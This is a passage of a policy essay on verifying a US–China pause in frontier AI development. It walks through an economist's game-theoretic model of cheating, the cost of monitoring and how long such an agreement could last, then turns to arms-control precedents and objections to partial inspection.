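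Gan, an economist, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If both pause and the follower then cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because its own research is slow and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

Both countries stop making their models more capable during the pause, but they keep building data centers, and compute doubles every six months. A program that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore has four times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. The gap in ability stays the same, but the follower can close it sooner.

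In Gan's example, each country can keep the agreement, worth 2.5, or cheat, worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does, it restarts its own program, and both countries are in a race worth 1. Cheating has no advantage on average if the chance of discovery in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. As the time for discovery shrinks, inspectors must work harder to reach that figure. An agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will give up more than that for monitoring.

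| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the agreement worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. Gan then changes the example in several ways.

| Change | The agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
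| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't begin |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country gains more by keeping the agreement. The figure of 31.8 months is where the calculation ends, because by then too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheated to catch up.

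Gan wrote partly in response to Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, count each other's chips, audit data centers and allow training only at audited sites. The five-year pause is much longer than any of the periods above.

The months are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration and took several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Modest changes to the inputs can greatly change the results. In that scenario, an immediate race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know it. With those risks in the model, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less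 deadly.

The model also assumes that a follower gains something important by overtaking a paused leader. Under Gan's own numbers, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting.

Gan's price of monitoring covers resources but, as he says, leaves out what transparency does to security. This is the largest omission, and the one Coe and Vaynman consider most important. As a rough estimate from his formula, no agreement could begin if monitoring cost about 75 percent more. An agreement would therefore fail on the first day if the secrets a country exposed were worth three-quarters as much to it as the cost of monitoring, and if their value grew with the amount of monitoring. Methods that expose less would let an agreement begin and then last longer.

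### Is partial verification worth having?

Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Wolfsthal's *Why Arms Control?* (2020) argues that verified treaties between Washington and Moscow may have kept the nuclear race from getting worse, and some of those treaties relied on inspection that both sides knew was incomplete. Katzke and Futerman, who see the AI race as a trust dilemma, are hopeful for another reason. They expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and to stay separate from the rest of the economy, and states have verified limits on technologies with those features before. Their expectation seems plausible for a single enormous project, but much less so if superintelligence grows out of ordinary commercial models, as Mythos's hacking skill did.

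Inspection can also calm a spiral by changing what each side believes. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is keeping an agreement, and each inspection would catch a cheat 32 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government's estimate rises to 60 percent, and after a second clean inspection to 68 percent. In the stag hunt of the first section, that is just enough for the government to hold back too. A government that fears a decisive first-mover advantage and needs 96 percent confidence would need nine clean inspections.

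Skeptics reply that the most important cheating could be too small to catch. In Gan's example, the 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a rival that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for months. If a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips to train today and better algorithms halve that number each year, a small team could train it on 625 chips in five years, and few people would know enough to reveal it. Nine clean inspections would prove little if the team worked somewhere inspectors never went, because every inspection would miss it for the same reason.

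A state may go unpunished even if inspectors catch it cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but didn't withdraw until 2019. A response that slow would be useless in Gan's model, where the window is never longer than a year.

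These are strong objections to a pause that must prevent every violation, but they are weaker against a limit that only has to prevent large ones. Between the wars, spies couldn't tell whether a battleship was slightly over its permitted weight, and this didn't much worry the Admiralty, because a slightly heavier ship wouldn't change who won a war. How much a small violation matters in AI depends on whether a small team could gain a decisive advantage. A government that thinks this is possible will not be satisfied by any inspection its rival would accept. If it thinks such an advantage would take a huge data center, it can tolerate some smaller-scale cheating.
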